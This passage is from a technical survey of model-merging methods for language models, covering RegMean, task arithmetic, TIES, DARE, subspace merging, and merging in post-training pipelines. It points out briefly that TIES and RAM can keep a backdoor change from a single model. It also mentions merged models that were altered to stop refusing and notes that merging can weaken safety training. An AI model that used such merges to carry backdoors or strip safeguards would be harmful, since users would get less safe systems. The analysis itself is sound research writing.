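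The researchers then simulated the method on 10 million public posts, treating each of more than 500,000 authors as a phone. Federated averaging needed 35 rounds to predict 10.5% of next words correctly, while a version in which each phone took only one training step per round needed 820 rounds. On a digit-recognition task, federated averaging also worked, though more slowly, when most simulated phones had examples of only two digits. However, too much training between rounds could make progress stall or reverse on one of the text tasks.

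*Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes merging as an extreme case of federated learning, with only one round. Each owner of a private dataset fine-tunes a model from the same base and publishes it, and a developer then combines the models. There is no second round to correct a bad average. The paper's method, RegMean (short for regression mean), is designed to make the merged model give the same outputs as each original model on that model's own data.

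The derivation is for a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. Let X₁ be the inputs that reach the layer when model 1 processes its training data, with one row per example, and let W₁ be the layer's weights. The layer's outputs are X₁W₁. RegMean looks for the table W that minimises

‖X₁W − X₁W₁‖² + ‖X₂W − X₂W₂‖².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

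X₁ᵀX₁(W − W₁) + X₂ᵀX₂(W − W₂) = 0.

Writing G₁ for X₁ᵀX₁ and G₂ for X₂ᵀX₂, the solution is

W = (G₁ + G₂)⁻¹(G₁W₁ + G₂W₂).

For example, two models might each have a layer with two inputs and one output. Model 1 has weights (2, 5), and its only training example is (1, 0), so it never uses the second weight. Model 2 has weights (7, 3), and its only example is (0, 1), so it never uses the first. The formula gives (2, 3), taking from each model the weight that its data uses. The merged layer outputs 2 on the first example and 3 on the second, matching the model trained on each. The plain average, (4.5, 4), outputs 4.5 and 4.

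The formula uses the training data only through the tables G. Each entry in G is the product of two of the layer's inputs, summed over all the examples. A data owner can compute these tables by running the data through the finished model once, without calculating gradients, and publish them with the weights. The tables together are about as large as the model. RegMean takes a plain average of the few weights outside linear layers.

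In a full network the solution is no longer exact, because merging also changes the earlier layers, so a later layer receives different inputs from those recorded in G. Jin and colleagues also found that the unmodified formula ruined some merged models. They fixed this by shrinking the entries of G that combine two different inputs, multiplying them by 0.9 for most models and by 0.1 for T5, a language model from Google.

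One test, repeated with three base models, merged five models that had each learned to recognise emotions in a different kind of text. The table gives the mean score over the five kinds of text.

| Method | RoBERTa-base | T5-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 23.98 | 34.19 | 33.86 |
| Ensemble | 27.21 | 38.89 | 28.93 |
| Plain average | 21.31 | 39.52 | 2.96 |
| Fisher merging | 28.27 | 39.28 | 10.88 |
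| RegMean | 38.73 | 40.32 | 38.31 |
| Joint training | 47.75 | 49.06 | 51.52 |
| Separate specialist for each kind of text | 51.02 | 49.38 | 52.53 |

RegMean did best among the merging methods and beat the ensemble, but joint training was about 9 to 13 points better, so a team that can pool its data has good reason to do so. The results also depended heavily on the base model. With T5, all three merging methods were within about a point of each other, while with DeBERTa the plain average was useless.

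These results are for models whose final classification layers also started from the same weights. When those layers started from different random weights, RegMean's score for DeBERTa fell from 38.31 to 18.83, below Fisher merging's 20.16. On kinds of text that none of the five models was trained on, the best single RoBERTa model scored 30.06, compared with 22.75 for RegMean.

### How "dataless" merging is

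Jin and colleagues call their method dataless because the person who merges the models never sees the training examples. Somebody still has to run examples through each model, though, and the methods differ in what they need:

| Method | What the merger needs besides the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | Nothing | – |
| Greedy soup | Validation scores | Labelled examples and a test of each candidate soup |
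| Fisher merging | An importance for every weight | Gradients on training inputs |
| RegMean | A table G for every linear layer | Layer inputs recorded on training data |

The description is fair if the data owners publish the importances or tables. For models already online without them, Jin and colleagues say that the developer needs a few training examples to compute them. A few hundred may be enough. Matena and Raffel got 73.4% on RTE with importances estimated from the full training set, and 72.7% with only 256 examples, which still beat plain averaging.

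Choosing merge settings also takes data. Matena and Raffel used up to 2,048 labelled validation examples to pick their merging coefficients. Even with a uniform soup, the developer needs some test data to check whether it works.

Statistics can also reveal something about private data, a risk that Jin and colleagues mention but did not measure. In the simplest case, a table G from a single example with inputs (2, 3) is

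| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Input 2 | 6 | 9 |

Anyone who sees the matrix can work out that the inputs were 2 and 3, or −2 and −3. Adding up thousands of examples hides the individual ones much better, but a large entry on the diagonal still shows that some input was often active. McMahan and colleagues give a similar warning about federated learning. If a simple model takes a list of words as input, the update from a phone can show exactly which words its owner typed. So keeping the data local reduces what others can learn about it, but doesn't guarantee privacy.

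### Later comparisons

Each of these papers reported that its own method outperformed the older ones, so comparisons by other researchers are useful. *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the emotion test with a greedy soup, Fisher merging and RegMean. The greedy soup was only slightly better than the best single model, which isn't surprising because soups are meant for models trained on the same data. Fisher merging and RegMean gave very different results depending on whether the final layers had started from the same weights.

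Du and colleagues proposed their own method, Evolver. It creates variants of the models by adding the difference between two of them to a third, and keeps a variant if it scores higher on held-out data. The basic version beat Fisher merging and roughly matched RegMean on some tasks. Combining Evolver with the older methods improved their results further. It tests every variant on labelled examples, although Du and colleagues describe it as needing no additional training data.

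This evidence is fairly old and comes from small models. The language models in the original papers on Fisher merging and RegMean have fewer than half a billion weights, far fewer than many models downloaded today, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to larger models. Lotfi and colleagues' Phi-2 experiment, in which an ensemble beat a plain average, is closer to current practice. A 2025 test on publicly available models, covered in the next section, also includes task arithmetic, which adds up the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model instead of averaging whole models.

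## Combining task vectors from models with different skills

Most current merging methods combine the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model. These changes form the fine-tuned model's task vector, which has one number for every weight:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base).

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.20 to 0.25, the task vector has 0.05 at that position. Merging methods differ in what they do to the task vectors before adding them to the base model. Task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and TSV-Merge are still standard baselines in papers such as *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026).

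### Task arithmetic: adding and subtracting

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, added the task vectors together, multiplied the sum by a merging coefficient λ, and added the result to the base model:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

If λ is 1/n, the base weights cancel and the formula gives the plain average of the models' weights. With five models, λ is 0.2, and raising it to 0.4 doubles every change to the base weights.

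Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight image tasks, including recognising cars and traffic signs, and identifying types of land in satellite photographs. They then merged the copies and measured normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the copy fine-tuned for that task. Normalised accuracy averaged 98.9% when they merged two models and 91.2% for the best merge of all eight.

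They also found that task vectors from different tasks are nearly at right angles to each other, and suggested that this is why adding them does little harm. Moving the weights along one vector barely changes their position along the others. But Song and Zheng warn that combined vectors can produce behaviour this geometry doesn't predict, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights.

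Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut that model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did slightly worse on both measures (1.8% and 17.2). Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the vector matters. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later work that used subtraction to reduce social bias and hallucination.

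Task vectors can also help when a task has no labelled data. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp data, Ilharco and colleagues started from the vector for classifying Amazon reviews. They then added a vector obtained by training on unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted the equivalent vector for Amazon text. For the smallest model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews.

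### TIES: trim, elect signs, average

Adding task vectors causes interference when one model raises a weight that another lowers. An important change also shrinks if a method averages it with small, unimportant changes from other models. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed three steps to reduce both problems:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. The default is to keep the top 20%.
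2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average. For each weight, take the mean of the changes that have the elected sign, leaving out zeros.

If A is the set of models whose trimmed change to a weight has the elected sign, the merged change is

τ(merged) = (sum of τᵢ over the models in A) / (number of models in A).

The merged model is θ(base) + λτ(merged), with λ = 1 by default.

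The table works through an example with three models and four weights, keeping the largest half of each task vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.05 |
| Plain average | 0.7 | −0.033 | −0.2 | 0 |
| A after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
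| C after trimming | 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | − | none |
| TIES | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.45 | 0 |

The methods agree on the first weight, which all three models raised by similar amounts. For the third weight, trimming removes B's opposing change, so the result is the mean of −0.5 and −0.4.

On the second weight, the plain average nearly cancels the changes, while TIES applies B's −0.4 at full size, even though the other two models moved the weight the other way. Skipping the trimming step would give the same result, because B's change is larger than the other two combined and decides the sign. Keeping B's change at full size is useful if a skill that the others lack depends on it. It also means that TIES doesn't reliably dilute a change found in only one model, which matters when that change is part of a backdoor.

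Yadav and colleagues found that a model performed about as well with only the largest 20% of its changes as with all of them. Electing the right signs is harder. In a test on eleven language tasks, TIES scored 66.4. When they replaced its elected signs with those from a jointly trained model, the score rose to 72.0, close to the joint model's own 73.1. This replacement isn't useful in practice, because someone who has the joint model doesn't need to merge.

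### DARE: drop at random and rescale

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", modifies each task vector before another method merges the vectors. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*). With p = 0.5, the vector (0.8, 0.1, −0.5, 0.05) might become (1.6, 0, 0, 0.1).

The division keeps the expected value of each change the same:

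p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ.

A layer adds up many weighted inputs, so the random errors from dropping changes partly cancel. If an output depends on n equal changes with equal inputs, the typical error relative to their total effect is √(p / ((1 − p)n)), where p is the fraction of changes dropped. For p = 0.9, this is about 5% when n = 4,096 and 75% when n = 16. This is an idealised case, but it fits Yu and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate more dropping. They could often remove 90% of the changes with little loss, and 99% from a maths model with 70 billion weights.

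DARE fails when the changes to the weights are large. Yu and colleagues tested it on a coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with a lot of extra training. When they computed the task vector relative to Llama 2 and dropped 10% of it, the model's score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to zero. They recommend DARE only when most changes are smaller than about 0.002.

Researchers disagree about why DARE works. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that dropping changes at random is sufficient but not necessary to preserve performance. On this account, an edit preserves performance if it is unrelated to how each change affects the loss.

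Dropping most changes makes it less likely that two models alter the same weight. With p = 0.9, both models keep their changes to a given weight only 1% of the time. But since DARE preserves each change on average, combining it with task arithmetic gives the same expected weights as task arithmetic alone.

The measured benefits of DARE are mixed. Yu and colleagues merged three models with 13 billion weights each, one for instruction following, one for maths and one for code. Adding DARE to task arithmetic raised the score on one coding test from 18.3 to 23.2 but lowered the score on a maths test from 58.5 to 56.5. DARE helped TIES more than it helped task arithmetic on instructions and code, but again lowered the maths scores. On smaller models, its average effect across five merging methods ranged from −0.03 to +0.84 points.

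### Subspace methods

TIES and DARE treat each weight separately. Subspace methods look at a layer's whole table of changes, because two models can interfere through combinations of weights that don't look like a conflict at any single position. They use singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of changes Δ as a sum of simple patterns:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one combination of the layer's inputs, v, and adds to one combination of its outputs, u. The singular value σ is the pattern's strength.

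In *No Task Left Behind*, Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025) found that how well a merged model does on a task correlates strongly (0.88) with how much of that task's changes lie within the main patterns of the merged table. They found no clear relationship between performance and the angle between the task vector and the merged vector. The merged model did well on related tasks, such as recognising digits and traffic signs, because they reinforced each other's patterns. It did badly on tasks that had little in common with the rest, such as recognising cars or textures.

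Their method, Iso-C, adds up the models' tables for each layer, decomposes the sum, and replaces every singular value with the mean of them all. Suppose two models each change a layer by

| 2 | 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |

and a third changes it by

| 0 | 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |

The sum has 4 and 1 on the diagonal, which are also its singular values. Iso-C replaces both with 2.5. With λ = 0.4, task arithmetic gives 1.6 and 0.4, which keeps less than half of the third model's change. Iso-C gives 1 and 1, which keeps all of the third model's change and half of the other two models'.

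TSV-Merge decomposes each model's table separately. When merging T models, it keeps the strongest 1/T of each model's patterns. For eight models and a table 4,096 wide, that is 512 patterns per model. It then adjusts all the patterns to be at right angles to each other and adds them up. The 1/T limit makes this possible, since a table that wide has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles. Crisostomi reports normalised accuracy of up to 97% for TSV-Merge in tests on 8, 14 and 20 image tasks. Keeping only the strongest patterns and separating them helped more in combination than the sum of their individual effects.

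*Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) objects that a singular value measures how large a change is, which may not match how much the change affects the model's behaviour.

### Choosing the coefficients

All of these methods have a coefficient, λ, which developers usually choose by merging the models with several values, testing each result on validation data for every skill, and keeping the best. Trying ten values of one shared coefficient takes ten merges, but trying ten for each of three models takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, so most people use a shared one. With TIES, developers also have to choose what share of the changes to keep. For their language models, Yu and colleagues tried coefficients between 0.5 and 1.0 and kept 50%, 70% or 90% of the changes.

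The scaling coefficient λ can matter more than any single step of TIES. On T5-base, Yadav and colleagues found that removing any one of the three steps lowered the score by 1.4 to 1.9 points, while fixing λ at 1 lowered it by 2.5.

The best settings also vary between sets of models. *NestedVLA* (2026) merges three robot-control models using TIES with a coefficient of 0.5 because that worked best on their task vectors. *AUTOMERGE* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. It divides a model into blocks and chooses a merging method and settings for each block by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick the next combination to test. Across language, image and driving models, this block-by-block search preserved 28% more of the original abilities than searching for one setting for the whole model. It took about 62% less time than fine-tuning a multi-task model.

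Developers also need to check how a tool applies λ, because some tools first divide the sum of the task vectors by the number of models, which is called normalisation. In the three-model example, λ = 1 gives the sum (2.1, −0.1, −0.6, 0) without normalisation and the average (0.7, −0.033, −0.2, 0) with it.

### A test on public models

The original experiments mostly merged models that researchers had trained on separate tasks. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merging on models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They started from Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, which have 3 to 8 billion weights and were already trained to follow instructions. For each of these base models, they downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions, including a theorem prover, a smart-home assistant and models altered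 to stop refusing requests.

For each base model, they drew 15 random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tuned models, and also merged all twelve. They used the same sets for every method and tested the merged models on sixteen general benchmarks covering common sense, science, medicine and reasoning. Besides the methods above, they tried Model Stock, which moves the plain average back towards the base model, and Subspace Boosting, which strengthens the weaker patterns in a merged table.

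The table gives the share of merges that beat the base model and the mean change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 88%, +0.50 | 100%, +0.74 | 100%, +1.02 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 77%, +0.06 | 82%, +0.09 | 100%, +0.13 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 85%, +0.14 | 87%, +0.18 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23%, −4.52 | 58%, −2.55 | 63%, −0.37 | 100%, +1.07 |
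| TIES with Subspace Boosting | 72%, +0.06 | 84%, +0.22 | 97%, +0.31 | 100%, +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 22%, −1.75 | 8%, −2.04 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 30%, −1.23 | 12%, −1.97 | 0%, −5.36 |

Task arithmetic beat the base model in every merge of six or more models. With twelve models, the gain ranged from 0.74 points for Qwen3 8B to 1.56 for Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are small, but only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their base, and on average they scored 1.11 points lower. TSV-Merge and Iso-C got worse as more models were merged. The column for twelve models has only one merge per base model, so its percentages are out of four.

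Hitit and colleagues also say that task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tuned model for three of the four base models, but the figures behind this claim are hard to reconcile. They list the best fine-tuned version of Qwen3 4B at 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, yet elsewhere report that a quarter of its fine-tuned versions beat the base. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between task arithmetic and the base model.

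Hitit and colleagues ran task arithmetic with normalisation, equal weights for every model and λ = 1, which is identical to plain averaging. With normalisation, accuracy barely changed between λ = 0.1 and 1.9, but fell at λ = 10. For twelve models, a normalised coefficient of 10 equals 10/12, or about 0.83, in Ilharco and colleagues' formula. Without normalisation, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. The study is therefore evidence for averaging these models and against adding up their task vectors at close to full strength.

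This is weaker evidence against the subspace methods, because Hitit and colleagues ran TSV-Merge and Iso-C at λ = 1 and report no search for a better value. These methods produced models 100 to over 300 units from the base model, compared with less than 50 for task arithmetic. Making singular values equal can't increase the size of a matrix of weight changes, so Iso-C must have started from the sum of the task vectors rather than their average. For twelve vectors of equal length at right angles, the sum is about 3.5 times as long as one vector, while the average is 0.29 times as long. Some of the damage may therefore come from moving too far from the base model, which a smaller λ might have prevented.

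TIES had the opposite disadvantage. After a search, Hitit and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.1 and kept only the largest 10% of changes, so the merged model stayed close to the base model and its performance could not improve or decline much.

The benchmarks measure general ability, so a merged model could score well while losing the theorem prover's skill. A smaller experiment in the same study tested specialist skills. For each Qwen model, Hitit and colleagues merged three maths models, three medical models, and all six together. With the 8-billion-weight model, merging all six did about as well on each subject as merging only that subject's models, with every method they used. With the 4-billion-weight model, Iso-C was less stable.

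### Where the newer methods do better

TIES has its clearest advantage when it merges small models trained on separate tasks. Yadav and colleagues merged seven language models or eight image models, each with under a billion weights. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, and "tuned" means they chose the settings on validation data.

| Method | T5-base | T5-large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
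| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES, default settings | 69.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| TIES, tuned | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Joint training | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |

Tuned TIES beat tuned task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points. It also beat Fisher merging and RegMean on all four models. The plain average scored 4 to 14 points below tuned task arithmetic. This is the reverse of the result on public models, probably because each specialist made changes that its task needed, and dividing them by seven or eight shrank them too much. A fixed coefficient isn't safe either, since λ = 0.4 scored lower than the plain average on ViT-B/32.

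TIES doesn't always perform best when the merged models have different skills. Lu and colleagues merged a chat model and a coding model, both based on Llama 2 7B, and found that task arithmetic beat TIES on all eleven measures of coding and knowledge, and beat plain averaging on ten of them.

### What changes with larger models

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) studied much larger models than those in the TIES paper, using Google's PaLM-2 language model with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned specialists for eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, and merged two, four, six or eight at a time. They ran 384 merges in total, using two versions of the base model, four merging methods and three random choices of specialists.

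The table shows how models merged from all eight specialists perform relative to those specialists. The base model had already learned to follow instructions. DARE-TIES applies DARE before TIES.

| Method | 1 billion | 8 billion | 24 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| TIES | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
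| DARE-TIES | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Joint training | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All four merging methods scored the same at 64 billion weights. Yadav and colleagues suggest that very large models have so much spare capacity that the choice of method stops mattering. It still mattered at 24 billion. Averaging eight models is task arithmetic with λ = 1/8, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.92 comes entirely from the value of λ.

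The base model affected the scores more than the merging method did. When the specialists were trained from the version of PaLM-2 that had only been pre-trained, merging eight 24-billion-weight models scored 0.46 with task arithmetic and 0.27 with each of the other methods. With 64-billion-weight models, the best score was 0.67.

Merging did relatively better on kinds of task that none of the specialists had learned. At 64 billion weights, the eight-way merges scored 1.09 or 1.10 times as high as the instruction-following base model, compared with 1.05 for joint training. At 24 billion weights, the best merge tied with joint training at 1.18.

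*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models merge more easily. With nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 for models with half a billion weights and 0.430 for models with 32 billion. Merging five specialists gave 85% of the total gain, and merging six gave 90%.

### Which method to try first

A developer should start with the plain average, then multiply the average task vector by a few other values and test each result. This is task arithmetic with one normalised coefficient. It needs only the weights and some validation data, and each merge takes little compute. It was the most reliable method on Hitit and colleagues' public models, and it matched or beat TIES in the eight-way PaLM-2 merges.

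For a mixed collection of downloaded models, normalised values around 1 are sensible to try. For specialists with clearly separate skills, the search should extend higher, perhaps to half the number of models, because plain averaging can dilute each skill too much. With eight models, that upper limit would be 4, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the original formula.

If the best of these merges still loses a skill that one of the specialists has, TIES or TSV-Merge is worth trying, especially with smaller models. Each method's coefficient needs to be tuned separately, since a comparison at default settings may mostly reflect which default coefficient was closer to the right size. DARE is a lower priority because its gains are inconsistent and its random choices add more variation to the test results.

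## What merging adds to post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a language model after pre-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers merge models at several points in this process. They average repeated runs of the same training, combine specialist models that they trained separately, and move a tuned model part of the way back towards an earlier version to recover lost abilities.

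### One pipeline from start to finish

Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, describes a pipeline built around merging in *Command A* (2025). The model, also called Command A, has 111 billion weights. After pre-training, Cohere built it in six steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model to follow instructions.
2. Fine-tune six copies of the result as specialists in code, maths, safety, multilingual text, answering from retrieved documents, and general use with long texts.
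3. Merge the six specialists.
4. Train six copies of the merged model further, one for each area, with reinforcement learning or with pairs of better and worse answers.
5. Merge these six.
6. "Polish" the merged model with more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mainly to match people's preferences.

Both merges are weighted averages. Cohere chose the merging coefficients by hand, raising a specialist's coefficient when the merged model was weak in that specialist's area, and then tried small changes around the best candidate. The coefficients must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and the effect on the other areas was hard to predict. Cohere also tried task vectors and SLERP, which follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line, but neither did significantly better than weighted averaging.

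Merging lowered scores by an average of 1.8% compared with the specialists. Most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's, and some improved. Code scores fell the most. Large changes to the merging coefficients changed the scores in an area by only 2–3%. This fits the PaLM-2 experiments, in which the choice of merging method stopped mattering for the largest models.

A little fine-tuning after a merge, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than usual, raised many scores to the specialists' level or higher. This polishing also made a large difference to human judgements. The table shows how often annotators preferred the model's answers to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a tie counting as half a win.

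| Type of prompt | Merged model | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% |

Repairing damage from merging can account for only part of this gain, because polishing also trains the model directly on human preferences, which would probably have helped an unmerged model too.

Cohere's developers spent much of their effort making the specialists compatible. They left out one specialist at a time to find any that harmed the others. Some conflicts came from small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' training data, and adding a little data from other areas to each specialist's training helped. Merging the highest-scoring reasoning model sometimes produced a worse combined model than merging a lower-scoring one.

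Cohere also merged models while building individual specialists. For the code specialist, it averaged the best two or three runs that differed only in their random seed, which gave a better starting point for further training. For the multilingual specialist, averaging runs helped slightly after supervised fine-tuning but not after preference training. Training on short texts weakened some specialists' handling of long ones, and averaging a specialist with the model it started from recovered much of that ability.

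This pipeline let teams work in parallel, each with its own data and training settings, and let Cohere rebalance the final model without retraining it. The main burden was testing, since Cohere used 500 measures to guide the final model. The 1.8% figure compares the merged model with the specialist models it was built from, so it doesn't show whether one joint training run would have done better.

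### Developers' use of merging in 2026

A more recent pipeline merges specialists only once, after reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, the largest with 375 billion weights. For that model, the university's team trained five specialists, one each in web search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to guess. Merging them took a few minutes.

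The largest K2-Horizon model is a mixture of experts, in which most layers contain 192 small subnetworks and send each token to only a few of them. Training a specialist therefore changes mainly the subnetworks that its data reaches. For the weights in these subnetworks, the team used a method called RAM, which averages the changes to each weight over only the specialists in which that weight changed. If a weight changed in only one specialist, the merged model keeps that change at full size. As with TIES, this can preserve a backdoor as well as a skill.

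Every token passes through the attention tables and the shared subnetworks, so all five specialists change them. To merge these parts, the team used ISO-merger, which keeps the starting model's singular values and combines the specialists' changes to the directions of the patterns. Keeping the singular values fixed discarded a median of only 1.4% of the change a specialist had made to a table.

The table gives scores before reinforcement learning, for the specialist in the relevant area, and after merging.

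| Benchmark | Starting model | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
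| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 37.8 | – | 46.1 |

Six of the benchmarks had a specialist model, and the merged model beat the specialist on four of them. On τ³-Banking, it kept 8.5 points of the specialist's 13-point gain. It also improved on Terminal-Bench, although no specialist was trained for it.

The team then fine-tuned the merged model on 330 billion tokens of examples, which took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for reinforcement learning. This raised the model's scores to 70.2 on Terminal-Bench and 34.0 on τ³-Banking. On both benchmarks, this fine-tuning contributed more than the specialists did.

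Fine-tuning after a merge doesn't always help. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model for a company's internal use, built from three reinforcement-learning specialists. Its developers merged two of them with SLERP, merged the result with the third, and chose the coefficients by grid search. They then tried several versions of a short fine-tuning stage but dropped it because it gave no net improvement.

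Some developers also average checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, before post-training begins. For all but its smallest model, the K2-Horizon team kept the learning rate constant throughout pre-training and averaged the last checkpoints, instead of lowering the rate towards the end. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports tests of 22 merges of checkpoints from late in training, but its developers kept the unmerged checkpoint they had already selected as their main base model.

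### Recovering abilities lost in alignment training

Training a model to give answers that people prefer can weaken abilities it already had, a loss known as the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues measured this loss in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), using OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. They first fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. Then, many times over, they had it write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) to pick the best one, and fine-tuned it on the chosen answers.

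As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension fell. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues tried to limit the damage by averaging the models from before and after this training, with α as the share of the later model. They compared this with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a LoRA adapter, and training the model to stay close to its earlier outputs. Every method recovered some ability but lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

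Averaging also did better on two of three benchmarks than replaying pre-training data, where the model trains on some of its old data alongside the new. Replay used up to four times as much old data as alignment data, which added a lot of computation but still covered only about 0.01% of the pre-training data. Averaging needs no extra training, though a developer still has to test several values of α.

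Lin and colleagues noticed that averaging only the lowest layers could improve both the reward and the older abilities. They then divided the network into blocks, gave each its own α, and chose the values to raise the reward while limiting the alignment tax. This improved the trade-off further, including on the larger Mistral-7B.

### Restoring calibration

Alignment training can also make a model overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions their developers released. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 40% of them are right, that group's gap is 0.5.

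The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base calibration error | Tuned calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by less than 3 points in each case, but calibration became far worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after tuning.

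Hu and colleagues merged each tuned model with its base, mostly using SLERP. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, the base model was 31.5% accurate and the tuned model 29.1%. A mixture with 70% of the tuned model reached 33.0%, and its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. For the 12- and 27-billion-weight Gemma models, the best mixture was over 4 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the tuned model. Model soups don't improve calibration. They average models that have all had the same kind of fine-tuning, whereas these mixtures include the base model, which is still well calibrated.

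These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, since Hu and colleagues appear to have picked the best mixture using the same benchmark scores they report. The best mixture for Llama was 70% tuned model on GPQA and 90% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but a developer can release only one mixture. Hu and colleagues suggest 50% as a reasonable default. Using more of the base model also made the Gemma models worse at following instructions, and it can weaken safety training, so the merged model needs new safety tests.

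The merge itself requires no training and can run without a graphics card. Temperature scaling, a standard alternative, also takes little compute. It adjusts a model's confidence by rescaling its scores, but can't improve its accuracy.

### Averaging reward models and policies

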